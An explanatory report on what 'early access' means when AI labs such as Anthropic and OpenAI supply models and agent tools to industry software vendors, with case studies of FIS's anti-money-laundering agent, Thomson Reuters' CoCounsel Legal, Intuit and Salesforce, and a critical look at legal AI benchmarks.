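# Early access to AI agents for industry software vendors: effects on customers and responsibility for failures

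## What does an AI lab supply to an industry software vendor, and what is early access?

Companies that develop frontier AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, sell other businesses the use of those models. Many of the buyers are software companies, and some of these serve a single industry, for example by providing account systems to banks or research tools to lawyers. They build the models into products that their clients already use every day. In 2026, much of this work involves agents, which are AI systems that plan steps, use software tools and take actions toward a goal. A software company that has a good relationship with a model developer can often start working with a new model or tool before its general release. Both sides call this early access, though the term covers several quite different arrangements.

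### From the lab to the person affected

A bank's software might flag an account for possible money laundering after a run of cash deposits, each just under the sum that the bank must report. An investigator would normally open several systems, copy out the transactions, look for earlier alerts and write up the case. An agent inside the bank's compliance software can pull the records, compare the pattern with known laundering methods and present the evidence to the investigator, who decides what to do. FIS, a large supplier of banking software, announced in May 2026 that it was building such an agent with Anthropic.

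The lab, here Anthropic, supplies the model. The industry software vendor (FIS) builds the agent and sells it to its customer, the bank. The last party is the account holder, whom the bank may report to the authorities and who ordinarily has a contract only with the bank. Often other companies are involved too, such as those that supply data to the agent. A cloud company may also come between the lab and the vendor, since Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network*, a web page for prospective partners, lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as ways to access its Claude models.

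In the labs' contracts, the "Customer" is whoever signs with the lab, which in this chain is the vendor. A promise to the "Customer" in Anthropic's terms is therefore usually made to the vendor, not to a bank that uses the vendor's software.

### Models, kits, connectors and engineers

A model by itself takes in text or images and returns text, so it can't open a case file. The vendor's software sends the model a request over the internet and gets an answer, and the vendor pays for the volume processed. Some vendors buy only this access to the model and write the rest of the software themselves.

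An agent development kit is ready-made code that a vendor can use to turn a model into an agent. The kit gives the model a goal and a list of tools it may call, such as "fetch transactions for this account". The model replies with a request to use one of them. The kit's code runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. The loop continues until the model returns a final answer or hits a limit the developer has set. OpenAI's kit is the Agents SDK. TechTarget's *OpenAI Frontier AI agent platform targets enterprises* lists it, along with a companion set of tools called AgentKit, as part of Frontier, the platform OpenAI introduced in February 2026 for companies to build and manage agents.

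The lab can also run the loop on its own machines, as Anthropic does with Claude Managed Agents. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* (May 2026) describes the service as providing sessions that last for hours, permissions for each tool, safe storage for passwords and a log of every tool call. The same release contained ten templates for finance work, including one for screening new clients' identity documents and one for closing the monthly books. Each template combines written instructions, data connections and "subagents", which are additional models that the main agent calls for specific sub-tasks. Such a template is already a good part of a product, and supplying it takes the lab well into work that vendors regard as their own.

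Connectors link the agent to other software. Most now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024. Before MCP, an AI application usually needed a custom link to each database or program. Under MCP, the owner of the data runs a small server that provides a list of its tools, what each one does and what input it needs. Any application that follows the protocol can read that list, pass it to its model and send the model's requests back to the server. A vendor can therefore write one MCP server for its case-management system and open it to agents built on Claude, GPT or anything else that supports the standard. Anthropic also distinguishes plain connectors, which give Claude access to a provider's data, from MCP apps, which put the provider's interactive screens inside Claude. The credit-rating company Moody's launched an MCP app in the May release.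 MCP apps place the vendor's product inside the lab's product, the reverse of the banking example.

The labs also supply forward-deployed engineers, who are lab employees that work inside another company to build and adapt a product there. These engineers may be more useful than the code to a vendor that lacks staff with experience deploying agents.

### Five things called early access

In the literal sense, early access means that a vendor tests a model the lab has not released. Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service, joined OpenAI's programme for such tests in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Parloa Joins OpenAI’s Early Model Testing Program as Deal Expands*. The two companies also planned engineering sessions on how the agents perform. With early access, a vendor can run the model on its own test cases, find out what breaks and have a product ready close to release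 day. The lab may still change the model before release, so the test results apply only roughly to the released version.

With a beta feature, the model itself may be on general sale while something around it is unfinished. When Anthropic released its finance templates, buyers could run them as plugins on any paid plan or through Managed Agents, and only Managed Agents was labeled "public beta". Similarly, OpenAI described agents that run on Amazon's Bedrock service as in "public preview" when it expanded its partnership with Amazon's cloud business at the re:Invent conference. A public beta gives a vendor no exclusivity, because competitors can sign up the same day. It also usually comes with weaker contractual promises than a finished service.

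In a trusted-access programme, the lab gives approved organisations a capability that it withholds from everyone else, usually because it could do damage if misused. The programme restricts who gets the capability more than when they get it, and the lab may never make it generally available. OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program* lets security vendors embed approved capabilities in what OpenAI calls "bounded product workflows", so the vendor's customers get selected outputs but not open-ended use of the model. OpenAI warns applicants that expressing interest does not guarantee inclusion or access to a model. Anthropic similarly restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a group that included Apple and JPMorgan Chase.

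These categories can overlap. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* that in June 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol first to about 20 partners whom the US government had approved, with broad access to come later. For those partners the model was both unreleased and gated, and the lab did not control access alone.

In a fourth arrangement, the vendor builds jointly with the lab's engineers. The vendor gets know-how early, but not necessarily a new model. FIS, for example, announced its work with Anthropic's engineers without claiming access to an unreleased version of Claude. *Introducing OpenAI Frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) named a small group of "Frontier Partners" that would work closely with OpenAI to design solutions and support their deployment. The group includes Harvey, which sells to law firms, and Abridge and Ambience,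 which sell to hospitals and clinics.

Finally, the vendor runs its own early release. It picks a few customers to try the product before the rest can buy it, as FIS did with two banks, BMO and Amalgamated Bank. The lab may have had no say in the choice. Most customers deal directly with only this one of the five, and they learn little about the others from it. A bank may pilot a new agent that runs on a beta service, which calls a model that has been on sale for a year. Or the agent may be mature and the model a week old. The risks differ in each case, so a customer offered "early access" should ask which layer the term refers to.

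### Why each side wants the arrangement

Early access appeals to vendors mostly because it gives them a head start. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told TechTarget that he expected OpenAI to pitch Frontier by saying that its partners get the latest features sooner and have unusual access to the engineers who build the models. His prediction of a sales pitch doesn't establish that partners do get ahead, but the pitch makes sense in a market where a competitor's product may run on the same model.

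Labs can also bring vendors buyers. In March 2026 Anthropic opened a marketplace where its corporate clients can buy other companies' software that runs on Claude, including Harvey's. Clients can pay with part of the annual sum they have already committed to Anthropic, and Anthropic takes no cut, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Unveils Amazon-Inspired Marketplace for AI Software* (2026). This spares vendors one of the slowest steps in selling to a large company, finding a budget. Anthropic's *Claude Marketplace* now offers legal, finance and engineering tools on those terms.

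A vendor that sees the lab as a possible competitor also has a defensive reason to stay close to it. Shares of legal software companies fell sharply in early February 2026, after Anthropic said that a Claude plug-in could review legal documents and contracts, Mint reported. OpenAI's Fidji Simo has tried to calm worries about competition, telling Fortune (2026) that OpenAI would not build everything itself and that Frontier could become a distribution route for some software companies. But a lab can distribute a vendor's product and also sell a template that does part of the same job.

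In return, the lab gains access to companies where it is not yet well known. Mark Beccue of the research firm Omdia told TechTarget that OpenAI's established rivals already have account managers, contracts and trust with large companies, and that these take years to build. A vendor such as FIS, whose systems hold the records of thousands of financial institutions, already has them. It also knows what an investigator's case file must contain and which shortcuts a bank examiner will object to, little of which is on the public internet for a model to learn from.

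The lab also gets feedback on its models. OpenAI says its forward-deployed engineers see where agents fail in real work and pass this directly to its researchers, who learn how the models need to change. Nicholas Lin, Anthropic's head of product for financial services, gave a more specific account in May 2026, in the interview about the new finance agents that Mint carried. Lin said that Anthropic tries to build the abilities a model will need six months ahead. Once Claude can do a task at all, even badly, clients report how well it does, and Anthropic brings that "back to the model". The company also uses reinforcement learning specific to finance, a training method in which a model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt adjusts its later behaviour. Lin said that this training includes none of the firms' client data.

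On Lin's account, then, Anthropic receives judgements about performance but not the records themselves. This is a company's description of its own practice, and Lin did not explain how a bank's complaint about a bad spreadsheet becomes a training task. Anthropic also offers a different arrangement. Its *Service Specific Terms* contain an optional "Development Partner Program", and a customer that switches it on allows Anthropic to use the data it submits, including to train models. "Customer" again means the party that signed with Anthropic. In the banking example, the vendor would decide whether to switch the program on, and only the bank's contract with the vendor could stop the vendor from using it on the bank's records.

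### The formal partner programmes

Both labs also run large public partner programmes, which are easy to confuse with early access. Anthropic launched the Claude Partner Network in March 2026 with $100 million for training, technical support and joint marketing. Salmon (2026) reported in *Anthropic commits USD $100m to Claude partner push* that it was open to firms that advise on AI and firms that build applications with Claude. OpenAI launched the OpenAI Partner Network in June with $150 million and a plan to train 300,000 certified consultants by the end of the year (OpenAI, 2026).

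Each programme ranks its members in three tiers. OpenAI's criteria are sales performance, technical skill, joint selling and deployment experience. *Introducing the Services Track and Partner Hub of the Claude Partner Network* (2026) gives Anthropic's exact requirements for consultancies. The lowest tier requires 10 certified people, two joint customers with Claude in live use and one public customer story; the highest requires 1,000 people, 100 customers and 15 stories. Anthropic's partnerships head told Millward (2026), in *Anthropic’s Corfield On AI Skills, Partner Growth, Enterprise Adoption*, that the company had about 42,000 registered partners by late August. That total shows demand for partner status but is very little evidence of privileged access.

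Members get training, technical support, sales help and marketing money. Neither lab promises early access to models in its launch announcement. Anthropic's closest statement is that the best partners use its newest models themselves before introducing them to clients, but those models may well be available for anyone to buy.

Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement*, the contract behind the programme, is more cautious than the announcements. Anthropic admits members at its sole discretion, guarantees no benefits and may change or end the programme at any time. A guide in Anthropic's partner portal gives the details of the benefits. Members need a separate agreement to use or resell Claude. Membership does not make a company Anthropic's agent or allow it to make promises on Anthropic's behalf. If a partner negotiates its own contract with Anthropic about the partnership, that contract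 prevails wherever it conflicts with the standard agreement. The closer collaborations probably rest on such contracts, in which case the public terms are a poor guide to them.

Much of the tier system is aimed at consultancies such as Accenture, Deloitte and PwC, which fall outside this report's main subject. A consultancy sells advice and labour, such as redesigning a client's work, connecting its systems and training its staff. An industry software vendor sells one product to many customers and keeps running and updating it, so a change to the underlying model can affect hundreds of banks or law firms at once. Anthropic lists the two in separate directories, one for services partners and one, "Powered by Claude", for businesses that build products on its models. Some companies do both kinds of work. In OpenAI's Daybreak programme, for instance, a security company can embed the model in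 its product, or it can let only its own trained staff use the model and deliver just the results to customers.

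## How does a lab's new capability become a working product?

In 2026, FIS and Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, each took an agent built on Anthropic's technology from public announcement to general sale in a little over five months. Most of what is known about the two projects comes from the companies themselves, but comparing their early updates with their later ones shows fairly well who controlled what.

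### The money-laundering investigation

Criminals launder money by moving it through accounts and businesses until its origin is hard to trace. US banks have to watch for this and report what looks suspicious. Monitoring software compares transactions with a set of rules and raises an alert when one matches. An analyst then does a Level 1 review, a quick check of whether the alert deserves more attention. FIS (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Datos Insights that 90 to 95 percent of alerts are false positives. Alerts that pass this review go to Level 2, where an investigator looks into the customer's history and the other parties to the payments. If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR), which includes a written account of what happened and why it looks wrong.

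Analysts spend 40 to 60 percent of investigation time just assembling data, according to a figure FIS cites from AnChain.AI, which sells compliance tools. FIS set out to automate the data assembly.

### What the agent does with an alert

FIS designed the agent to run alongside a bank's existing monitoring and case-management software. The agent starts work only after a transaction triggers an alert, so the bank's own rules still determine which transactions get reviewed.

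When the agent receives an alert, it first works out what is normal for the customer, based on the type of customer, their past activity and what the bank expected. It then gathers evidence from the bank's core systems, the central software that keeps the accounts and posts transactions. Two of FIS's core systems have a built-in connection to the agent, and FIS said in May that banks on other companies' systems could connect through open standards. The agent also compares the customer's activity with known money-laundering methods.

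The customer's background matters because figures that are normal for one customer can be suspicious for another. A seaside hotel that deposits far more cash in July than in January is probably just busier in summer. A run of $9,500 deposits, just under the $10,000 reporting threshold, is harder to explain. The agent should tell such cases apart, give the analyst its reasons, and link each statement to the record, document or check image that supports it.

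In May FIS also said that the agent would bring the highest-risk cases to investigators' attention, which implies a ranking. The company didn't explain how the ranking would work, and its October announcement describes recommendations on alerts and cases without mentioning one. The omission matters because a ranking error is harder to notice than an error in a summary, which an analyst can catch by following the links. When the ranking is wrong, a case that needs attention sits near the bottom of the queue.

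The software only makes recommendations, and it won't close a case until an analyst explicitly confirms it. It logs the recommendation, the reasoning and the analyst's final decision. FIS controls the confirmation requirement and the log. The bank sets its own thresholds and procedures, which FIS keeps separate from those of other banks, and decides how long analysts get to check the evidence before confirming.

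### Anthropic's engineers and FIS's ownership

Besides supplying the model, Anthropic had members of its Applied AI team and its forward-deployed engineers work inside FIS to help design the agent and teach FIS's staff to build later ones on their own. Anthropic also helped write the evaluation frameworks, which are procedures for testing whether an agent's work is good enough, that the agent had to pass. FIS plans to reuse these frameworks for agents that handle credit decisions, deposit retention, customer onboarding and fraud prevention.

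The companies' account of who built the agent changed over the summer. In May Jonathan Pelosi, Anthropic's head of financial services, said Anthropic had embedded its team in FIS to build the agent "together". In October FIS said it "developed and owns" the agent, and described Anthropic's part as support. Both can be true, since two companies can design a product jointly and only one of them own it. But the October wording is more useful to a bank's lawyers because it identifies a single supplier.

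FIS runs the agent in its private cloud, using Claude models. In May, it had promised that client data would remain within infrastructure it controls "at all times". Because Claude has to process that data, the promise is literally true only if Claude also runs in an environment that FIS controls, perhaps through one of the cloud services that offer it. FIS didn't explain in either announcement how the agent connects to Claude, which version it uses, or who decides when to move to a newer one.

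In July FIS said that it was testing Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's controlled-access programme for defensive security work. FIS uses the model to scan its own systems for vulnerabilities and describes this as separate from its commercial agents. A bank that buys the anti-money-laundering agent has no reason to assume that it runs on Mythos 5.

### From two banks to general sale

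When FIS announced the agent on May 4, it said that BMO and Amalgamated Bank were "in development" with it and would be among the first to deploy it. Other FIS clients would get it in the second half of the year. FIS kept to that schedule, putting the agent on sale on October 15 under a narrower name, the AML (anti-money laundering) Investigations Agent. It also went beyond its original promise by offering the agent to any US-based bank, including those that use no other FIS products.

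Amalgamated, a New York bank, was a design partner. It compared its existing investigation work with what the agent should be able to do. FIS was still deploying the agent there on the day of the general release. The October announcement doesn't mention BMO. FIS called Amalgamated "one of" its design partners, so BMO may well still be involved, but FIS hasn't said.

General availability meant that banks could buy FIS's anti-money-laundering agent, but FIS did not name any bank that had finished deploying it. The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026) noted that the large time savings FIS advertised were projections rather than measurements from live use.

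### CoCounsel Legal: from fixed skills to a plan

The legal start-up Casetext launched CoCounsel in 2023, and Thomson Reuters bought the company the same year. CoCounsel first offered "skills", each a set routine for one kind of task. A lawyer chose a skill or wrote a detailed prompt, got a result and went on to the next task. This worked well for tasks that someone had foreseen. But as Thomson Reuters added skills, the software that directed requests to them grew more complicated, and users had to learn which skills existed and how to combine them. In *Rebuilding for the Agent Era*, Thomson Reuters' chief technology officer, Hron (2026), gave this as the reason for starting again.

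For the new version, Anthropic supplied Claude and the Claude Agent SDK, its kit for building agents. Hron told Computer Weekly that the rebuild took an "agent-first approach with coding agent orientation". The phrase fits the kit's origin in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A coding agent searches files and revises its plan as it goes, and legal research involves similar work with cases and contracts instead of source code. According to Thomson Reuters' *From capability to confidence*, the kit lets CoCounsel plan, delegate and coordinate several tools, whereas the old version carried out separate tasks in sequence.

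A lawyer now describes the job in plain language. The system proposes a plan, which the lawyer can change, then chooses tools, retrieves material and adapts the plan to what it finds. One early tester, a partner at the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, asked a broad question about recent cases in two federal circuits under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts automated calls. The system focused on how the two circuits treat "ascertainability", or whether a court can identify the members of a class action. The example comes from Thomson Reuters' marketing, so it is weak evidence of quality, but it does illustrate the purpose of planning, because nobody is likely to have built a skill for that comparison.

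### Legal retrieval and citation checking

Language models don't hold a complete and current copy of the law, so the agent has to look it up. Thomson Reuters built tools that let it search Westlaw, which contains court decisions and statutes, and Practical Law, a library of guides and model documents. Another tool lets it check KeyCite, which shows whether later courts have overruled or questioned a case. Thomson Reuters (2026) counts 1.9 billion documents in Westlaw and Practical Law and 1.4 billion KeyCite signals. With permission, the agent can also search a law firm's own files. Thomson Reuters adds the same kinds of labels and citation data to these files as to its published material.

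Anyone can build on the same Anthropic kit, so this content is the hardest part of the product for a competitor to copy. Two Thomson Reuters product heads, Ashraf and Colbert (2026), write in *CoCounsel Legal, Reimagined. Fewer Steps. Bigger Outcomes* that Claude provides the reasoning, while Thomson Reuters designs the workflows, connects the content and operates the whole system.

Even with good sources, a legal draft can go wrong in several ways. A cited case may not exist, or it may not contain the quoted words. The draft may also quote a real case exactly but misstate what the court decided, which is worse because it is harder to spot. Thomson Reuters uses different checks for these errors. One is a "citation ledger" that tracks every source the agent brings into its context and the specific passages it reads, so a lawyer can trace a statement back to its origin. The ledger can show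 that a passage was in the agent's context, but not that the agent interpreted it correctly.

A separate feature, Deep Research Verify, therefore checks whether the cited authority supports an assertion. Thomson Reuters (2026) gave no error rate for it in the launch announcement. Westlaw Brief Builder, which drafts court motions, also checks quotations and citations. It stops at key points for the lawyer to choose the arguments, facts and authorities to rely on, so the lawyer can correct a bad line of argument before the software writes it up at length. In the FIS agent, by contrast, the required confirmation comes at the end, when an analyst closes a case.

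CoCounsel uses other models besides Claude. Its Tabular Analysis feature, which lets users ask up to 100 questions about as many as 10,000 documents, runs on Thomson, Thomson Reuters' own language model. Hron calls the company "model agnostic", meaning that it can change the models under the product. Thomson Reuters chooses those models and decides when a feature is ready. Its licensed attorneys define a correct output for each type of task, and a new capability must improve on that benchmark before release. On the company's own test in March, the system completed about three quarters of the tasks.

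### Beta, early access and launch

Thomson Reuters opened a waiting list on March 10 and started the beta on April 20. Ramanathan (2026), in *CoCounsel Legal*, listed Troutman Pepper Locke, Morgan Lewis, Carlton Fields, Caplin & Drysdale and four unnamed large enterprises among the participants. Other customers had to join the waiting list (Artificial Lawyer, *Next Gen CoCounsel To Offer ‘Fiduciary-Grade’ Legal AI*, 2026). The testers used the unfinished product on real matters.

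Feedback from lawyers in the beta changed CoCounsel Legal. Thomson Reuters' *Behind the build of the next generation of CoCounsel Legal* (2026), a monthly log of the project, describes how a research team used AI to group the feedback into themes every week. One request concerned edits to existing documents. CoCounsel could already edit a Word file and mark the changes, but lawyers had to download the file to see them, return to the application to ask for a correction, and then download the file again. In July the developers added a switch that shows deletions in red and additions in green inside the application. The idea came from watching lawyers work, which a vendor can do during a beta, and had little to do with the model's abilities.

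Early access began in the week of June 22, when every CoCounsel Legal customer in the United States got a switch for moving between the old version and the new one, LawNext (2026) reported. The new version still lacked some of the old features, but Thomson Reuters told customers that this was "not a beta". The company used "beta" for a stage limited to selected testers and "early access" for the release to all US customers. Neither term referred to Thomson Reuters' own access to Anthropic's models, and the company did not say that it had used an unreleased model.

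General availability followed on August 20, again only in the United States, with Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia due later in the year. It was still unclear when lawyers would be able to use CoCounsel from inside Claude through an expanded connection. The launch announcement listed the connection as an August launch, but in the project log for the same month, Thomson Reuters said it was "coming soon as a pilot" for qualifying customers.

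### What "fiduciary-grade" means

A fiduciary is someone whom the law obliges to put another person's interests first, as a lawyer must do for a client. Thomson Reuters uses "Fiduciary-Grade AI" as a trademark for a standard that it wrote itself. The definition that Thomson Reuters (2026) published on May 27 has four principles:

- The system draws its substantive outputs from authoritative, specialist content, and a professional can trace every material output to a source. It also has access to the data and tools that the task requires.
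- Privacy and security are part of the system's structure and do not depend on optional settings.
- Credentialed experts help to design, test and refine the work. The system brings a professional back in when it meets ambiguity or risk, and customers can reach human support in real time.
- The system leaves a record of what it did and what it relied on, so that a professional, and where necessary a court or regulator, can judge the result.

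A lawyer can test whether a product meets parts of the definition, for instance by following a citation. But the definition sets no maximum error rate and does not provide for outside certification. Its first principle also favours companies that own large collections of legal content, and Thomson Reuters owns one of the largest.

The label doesn't make the software a fiduciary. In an earlier version of the standard, dated May 13, Thomson Reuters (2026) wrote that AI assumes no additional accountability as it takes on more work, and that accountability "remains entirely human". Yet in March, Ashraf and Colbert wrote that the company's role included "standing behind the outcomes". The two statements are consistent only if standing behind an outcome means something less than accepting liability for it. A law firm would have to check its contract to see whether the company accepts liability.

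### Intuit and Salesforce

Intuit, which makes the tax program TurboTax and the accounting program QuickBooks, has an arrangement with OpenAI that looks more like a large supply contract. OpenAI (2025) announced it on November 18, 2025 as a multi-year partnership with a new agreement worth more than $100 million, presumably money that Intuit will spend on OpenAI's models and services. The models help run some of Intuit's agents, for tasks that can include cash-flow forecasting, tax preparation and payroll, and Intuit applies its own privacy and security safeguards. The deal also brings Intuit's apps into ChatGPT, where a user might estimate a tax refund or look for a credit card. There, Intuit supplies the financial data and specialist functions, and OpenAI controls the screen where the customer sees them. The companies announced no embedded engineers, test customers or release dates for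 particular agents. OpenAI counted Intuit among more than a million business customers, so the contract's size is not evidence of early access to models.

Unlike the specialist vendors, Salesforce sells customer-management software to companies in almost every industry. Its Claudeforce partnership with Anthropic, which Salesforce (2026) announced on August 26, also runs in both directions. A jointly built plugin with 37 sales skills lets salespeople work with their Salesforce records inside Claude. Any change to a record goes through Salesforce, so the customer's existing business rules still apply, and Anthropic's *Salesforce in Claude* adds that the salesperson approves updates first. Salesforce's chief executive spoke of "launching" Claudeforce in August, but only selected pilot customers could use the plugin until the open beta of September 15. Claude also became the default model for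 Slack and for several Salesforce tools, including Agentforce Coworker. In October 2025, Anthropic had announced it only as a "preferred" model for the Agentforce platform. Customers can change the default, but those who keep it can become dependent on Claude. Salesforce did not say that it had withdrawn other models, according to PPC Land's *Salesforce puts 37 prebuilt sales skills inside Claude for pilot customers* (2026). Salesforce and Anthropic also buy each other's products, but they disclosed no contract value, duration or exclusivity. IT Masters Mag's *Salesforce AIforce* reported that Salesforce also announced an alliance with OpenAI on September 16.

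### The four cases compared

The dates below are those the companies announced.

| Case | What the lab supplied | What the vendor added | Who tried it first | Public dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIS AML Investigations Agent | Claude models, embedded engineers, help with evaluation methods | Banking data and connections, private cloud, access controls, audit log | Amalgamated Bank as design partner; FIS named BMO in May but not in October | Announced May 4, 2026; on sale to US banks October 15, 2026 |
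| CoCounsel Legal (Thomson Reuters) | Claude and the Claude Agent SDK | Westlaw, Practical Law and KeyCite, citation checks, attorney-written tests, its own Thomson model | Four named law firms and four unnamed enterprises, among others | Waiting list March 10, 2026; beta April 20; early access from the week of June 22; US general availability August 20 |
| Intuit and OpenAI | OpenAI models and a place for Intuit's apps in ChatGPT | Financial data, credit models, tax and accounting software, safeguards | No test customers named | Agreement November 18, 2025; apps promised "soon"; no dates for individual agents |
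| Claudeforce (Salesforce) | Claude as a default model, joint work on 37 sales skills | Customer records, business rules, permissions | Unnamed pilot customers | Announced August 26, 2026; plugin in open beta September 15, 2026 |

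## What do customers gain, and how strong is the evidence?

Vendors and labs advertise four main benefits to customers such as banks and law firms: earlier use of new AI capabilities, agents that obey the customer's existing permissions and use its existing records, less integration work, and some influence over the product. Only the first depends on a vendor's early access to a lab's models. A customer could get the other three from any vendor that integrates a model well and listens to its users.

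### What a head start is worth

OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and within days two sellers of legal AI, Harvey and Legora, commented on its performance. Legora gave more detailed results, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The company gave its agent 41 documents and had it check every figure in a set of draft accounts against the supporting schedules. The agent finished within minutes and found all four errors that Legora had planted, including a £500,000 gap in the revenue note. Legora reported an improvement of nearly 40 percent over the previous model on this workflow, but the average improvement across all the tasks in its own benchmark was about 3 percent.

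A firm that mainly checks accounts might therefore gain a lot from early access to the new model, but most firms would barely notice. The advantage is also short-lived, because competitors can use the same model once the lab releases it generally, and another model soon follows. Harvey, for example, added Claude Opus 4.8 only six weeks after Opus 4.7.

Agents' compliance with permissions depends mostly on the vendor's own software. Law firms and banks use "ethical walls" to stop staff on one side of a conflict of interest from seeing the other side's files. Intapp (2026), which sells software for managing these walls, announced in February that it would build agents on Claude that comply with them. *OpenAI brings GPT-6 Astra to legal industry with tools for law firms*, in The Indian Express, reports that by September OpenAI was also working with Intapp and said its legal integrations kept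 a firm's existing permissions. Since Intapp works with both labs, the walls presumably don't depend on privileged access to either. Intapp's announcement includes no test of how reliably the agents comply with the walls.

The claim about integration work is more plausible, but it has little to do with Anthropic. FIS said in May that its anti-money-laundering agent could reach a bank's data "without new integrations", because FIS already runs the systems that hold the data. That helps FIS's existing clients much more than banks that use other systems.

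A few customers gain influence over the product. Amalgamated Bank (2026), one of the two pilot banks, said that its compliance staff would help FIS and Anthropic design how the agent assembles evidence and picks out the riskiest cases. Banks that buy the agent now get a design that another bank's compliance staff helped shape, though Amalgamated hasn't said what its staff changed.

### Hours, days and minutes at FIS

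In its May announcement, FIS promised to cut investigations "from hours to minutes" in one sentence and "from days to minutes" in another. Both could be true if the hours are working time and the days include time a case waits in a queue, but FIS did not explain the difference. The agent was still in development, and FIS had no measurements to report for either claim. It said it would later evaluate cost per case, low-value manual work and review time, but did not list missed money laundering.

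The October announcement has more precise figures. FIS projected that the agent would cut the first review of an alert at Amalgamated by more than 90 percent, a full investigation by about 98 percent, and the writing of a suspicious activity report by more than 80 percent. These projections rest on the comparison the bank made as a design partner, not on live use, and FIS gave no figures for BMO.

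FIS itself cites an estimate that assembling data takes up only 40 to 60 percent of investigation time. If that is right, the 98 percent saving looks especially ambitious, because an agent that did all of that work instantly would save at most 60 percent. To save 98 percent, it would also have to do nearly all of the analysis and writing, leaving about ten minutes of human work in an investigation that used to take eight hours. Amalgamated's cases may involve more data assembly than the industry average, but ten minutes is still a short time to check an agent's reasoning about months of transactions.

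Investigating agents can be tested for accuracy as well as speed. *AMLBench* (2026) gives agents a few initial clues from real cases of money laundering on blockchains, the public ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, and compares the transfers they trace with an annotated record of each case. Its scores wouldn't carry over to FIS's product, because bank accounts are too different from blockchains. But a similar test on bank records would show how many suspicious payments the agent misses, which none of FIS's figures show.

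### BigLaw Bench and the 90.9 percent

When Anthropic launched a set of legal tools on May 12, 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 90.9 percent on Harvey's BigLaw Bench, which the magazine called the legal industry's most closely watched AI benchmark. Harvey (2026) had published the score almost a month earlier, on April 16, after testing the model under early access.

Harvey's own lawyers wrote the test. They started from time entries, the notes that lawyers keep of billable work, and turned them into tasks such as drafting a board resolution or finding contradictions in trial exhibits. Each task has a rubric. According to Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024), a response earns points for each thing it should contain and loses points for faults such as invented facts, irrelevant material or the wrong tone:

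*answer score = (points earned − points deducted) ÷ points available*

If a memo is worth 20 points, and the model earns 19 but loses one for an invented fact, it scores 18/20, or 90 percent. Harvey interprets this as the share of a lawyer-quality piece of work that the model completes. Opus 4.7 scored 90.9 percent overall, but it had perfect scores on only 45 percent of the tasks and scored below 80 percent on about one in eight. Harvey's evaluators also noticed non-standard citations and too much detail. Lawyers would also want to know how often the model backs its correct statements with an accurate source. Harvey measures this with a separate "source score" but did not publish one for Opus 4.7.

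Harvey has commercial ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI invested in it twice in 2023, according to Harvey's news page, and the two companies built a case-law model together, according to an OpenAI customer story. Harvey also sells its clients access to Claude. Anthropic uses the benchmark in its marketing, where *Claude for legal teams* includes the 90.9 percent in a testimonial about being "excited to deepen our partnership". Because Harvey deals with both labs, it has no obvious reason to favour Claude over GPT, but it does have a reason to want AI to look good at legal work. When the benchmark came out in 2024, the analyst Neil Cameron praised the effort but said that law firms badly needed a "non-partisan" benchmark, according to Legal IT Insider's *The Gen AI LLM benchmarking war starts here*.

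Harvey's latest BigLaw Bench score for a Claude model is 91.1 percent, for Opus 4.8 in May. In the same post, Harvey (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 scored 10.4 percent on another of its tests, the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB). It also reported a LAB score of 7.1 percent for Opus 4.7, which had scored 90.9 percent on BigLaw Bench. When Harvey (2026) introduced Claude Opus 5 in July, it gave only a LAB score, 11.7 percent.

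BigLaw Bench and LAB set different tasks and grade them differently. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) reported that Harvey itself says BigLaw Bench measures short pieces of reasoning. In LAB, the agent gets a client's files, some of them irrelevant, and a brief instruction like one a partner might give an associate. It has to produce a finished document, and it passes only if it meets every criterion in the rubric. LAB therefore tests something much closer to what vendors now sell as an agent.

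### Outside tests of professional work

Two independent testing firms, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, run LAB on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked first of 44 models on November 19. It met 96.3 percent of the individual criteria but passed only 27.1 percent of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed 16.3 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 5 percent.

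Small gaps in the work explain most of the difference between those two kinds of score. Suppose a task has 30 criteria and a model has a 96 percent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all 30 is only 29 percent (0.96³⁰). The criterion it misses may be trivial, or it may be finding the clause that lets a supplier cancel its contract when the company changes hands. The lawyer doesn't know which one the model missed, so she has to check all 30.

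Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* is stricter still, giving a task no credit if the document contains a material hallucination, an invented statement that would mislead the reader on a substantive point. The highest score is 20.8 percent, for Astra for Law 6.2, OpenAI's legal version of its model with a built-in search of legal sources. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 15 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 7.2 percent.

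These results are better evidence than Harvey's own because the testers don't sell legal software, but the tests aren't fully independent. Harvey wrote the tasks and helped build Artificial Analysis's current version. Both firms use language models as judges, and Harvey has had to remove 17 criteria that no model could have met. Neither firm reports how many of the tasks a human associate would pass under the same rule, so it's unclear whether a score of 27 percent is poor or respectable by a law firm's standards.

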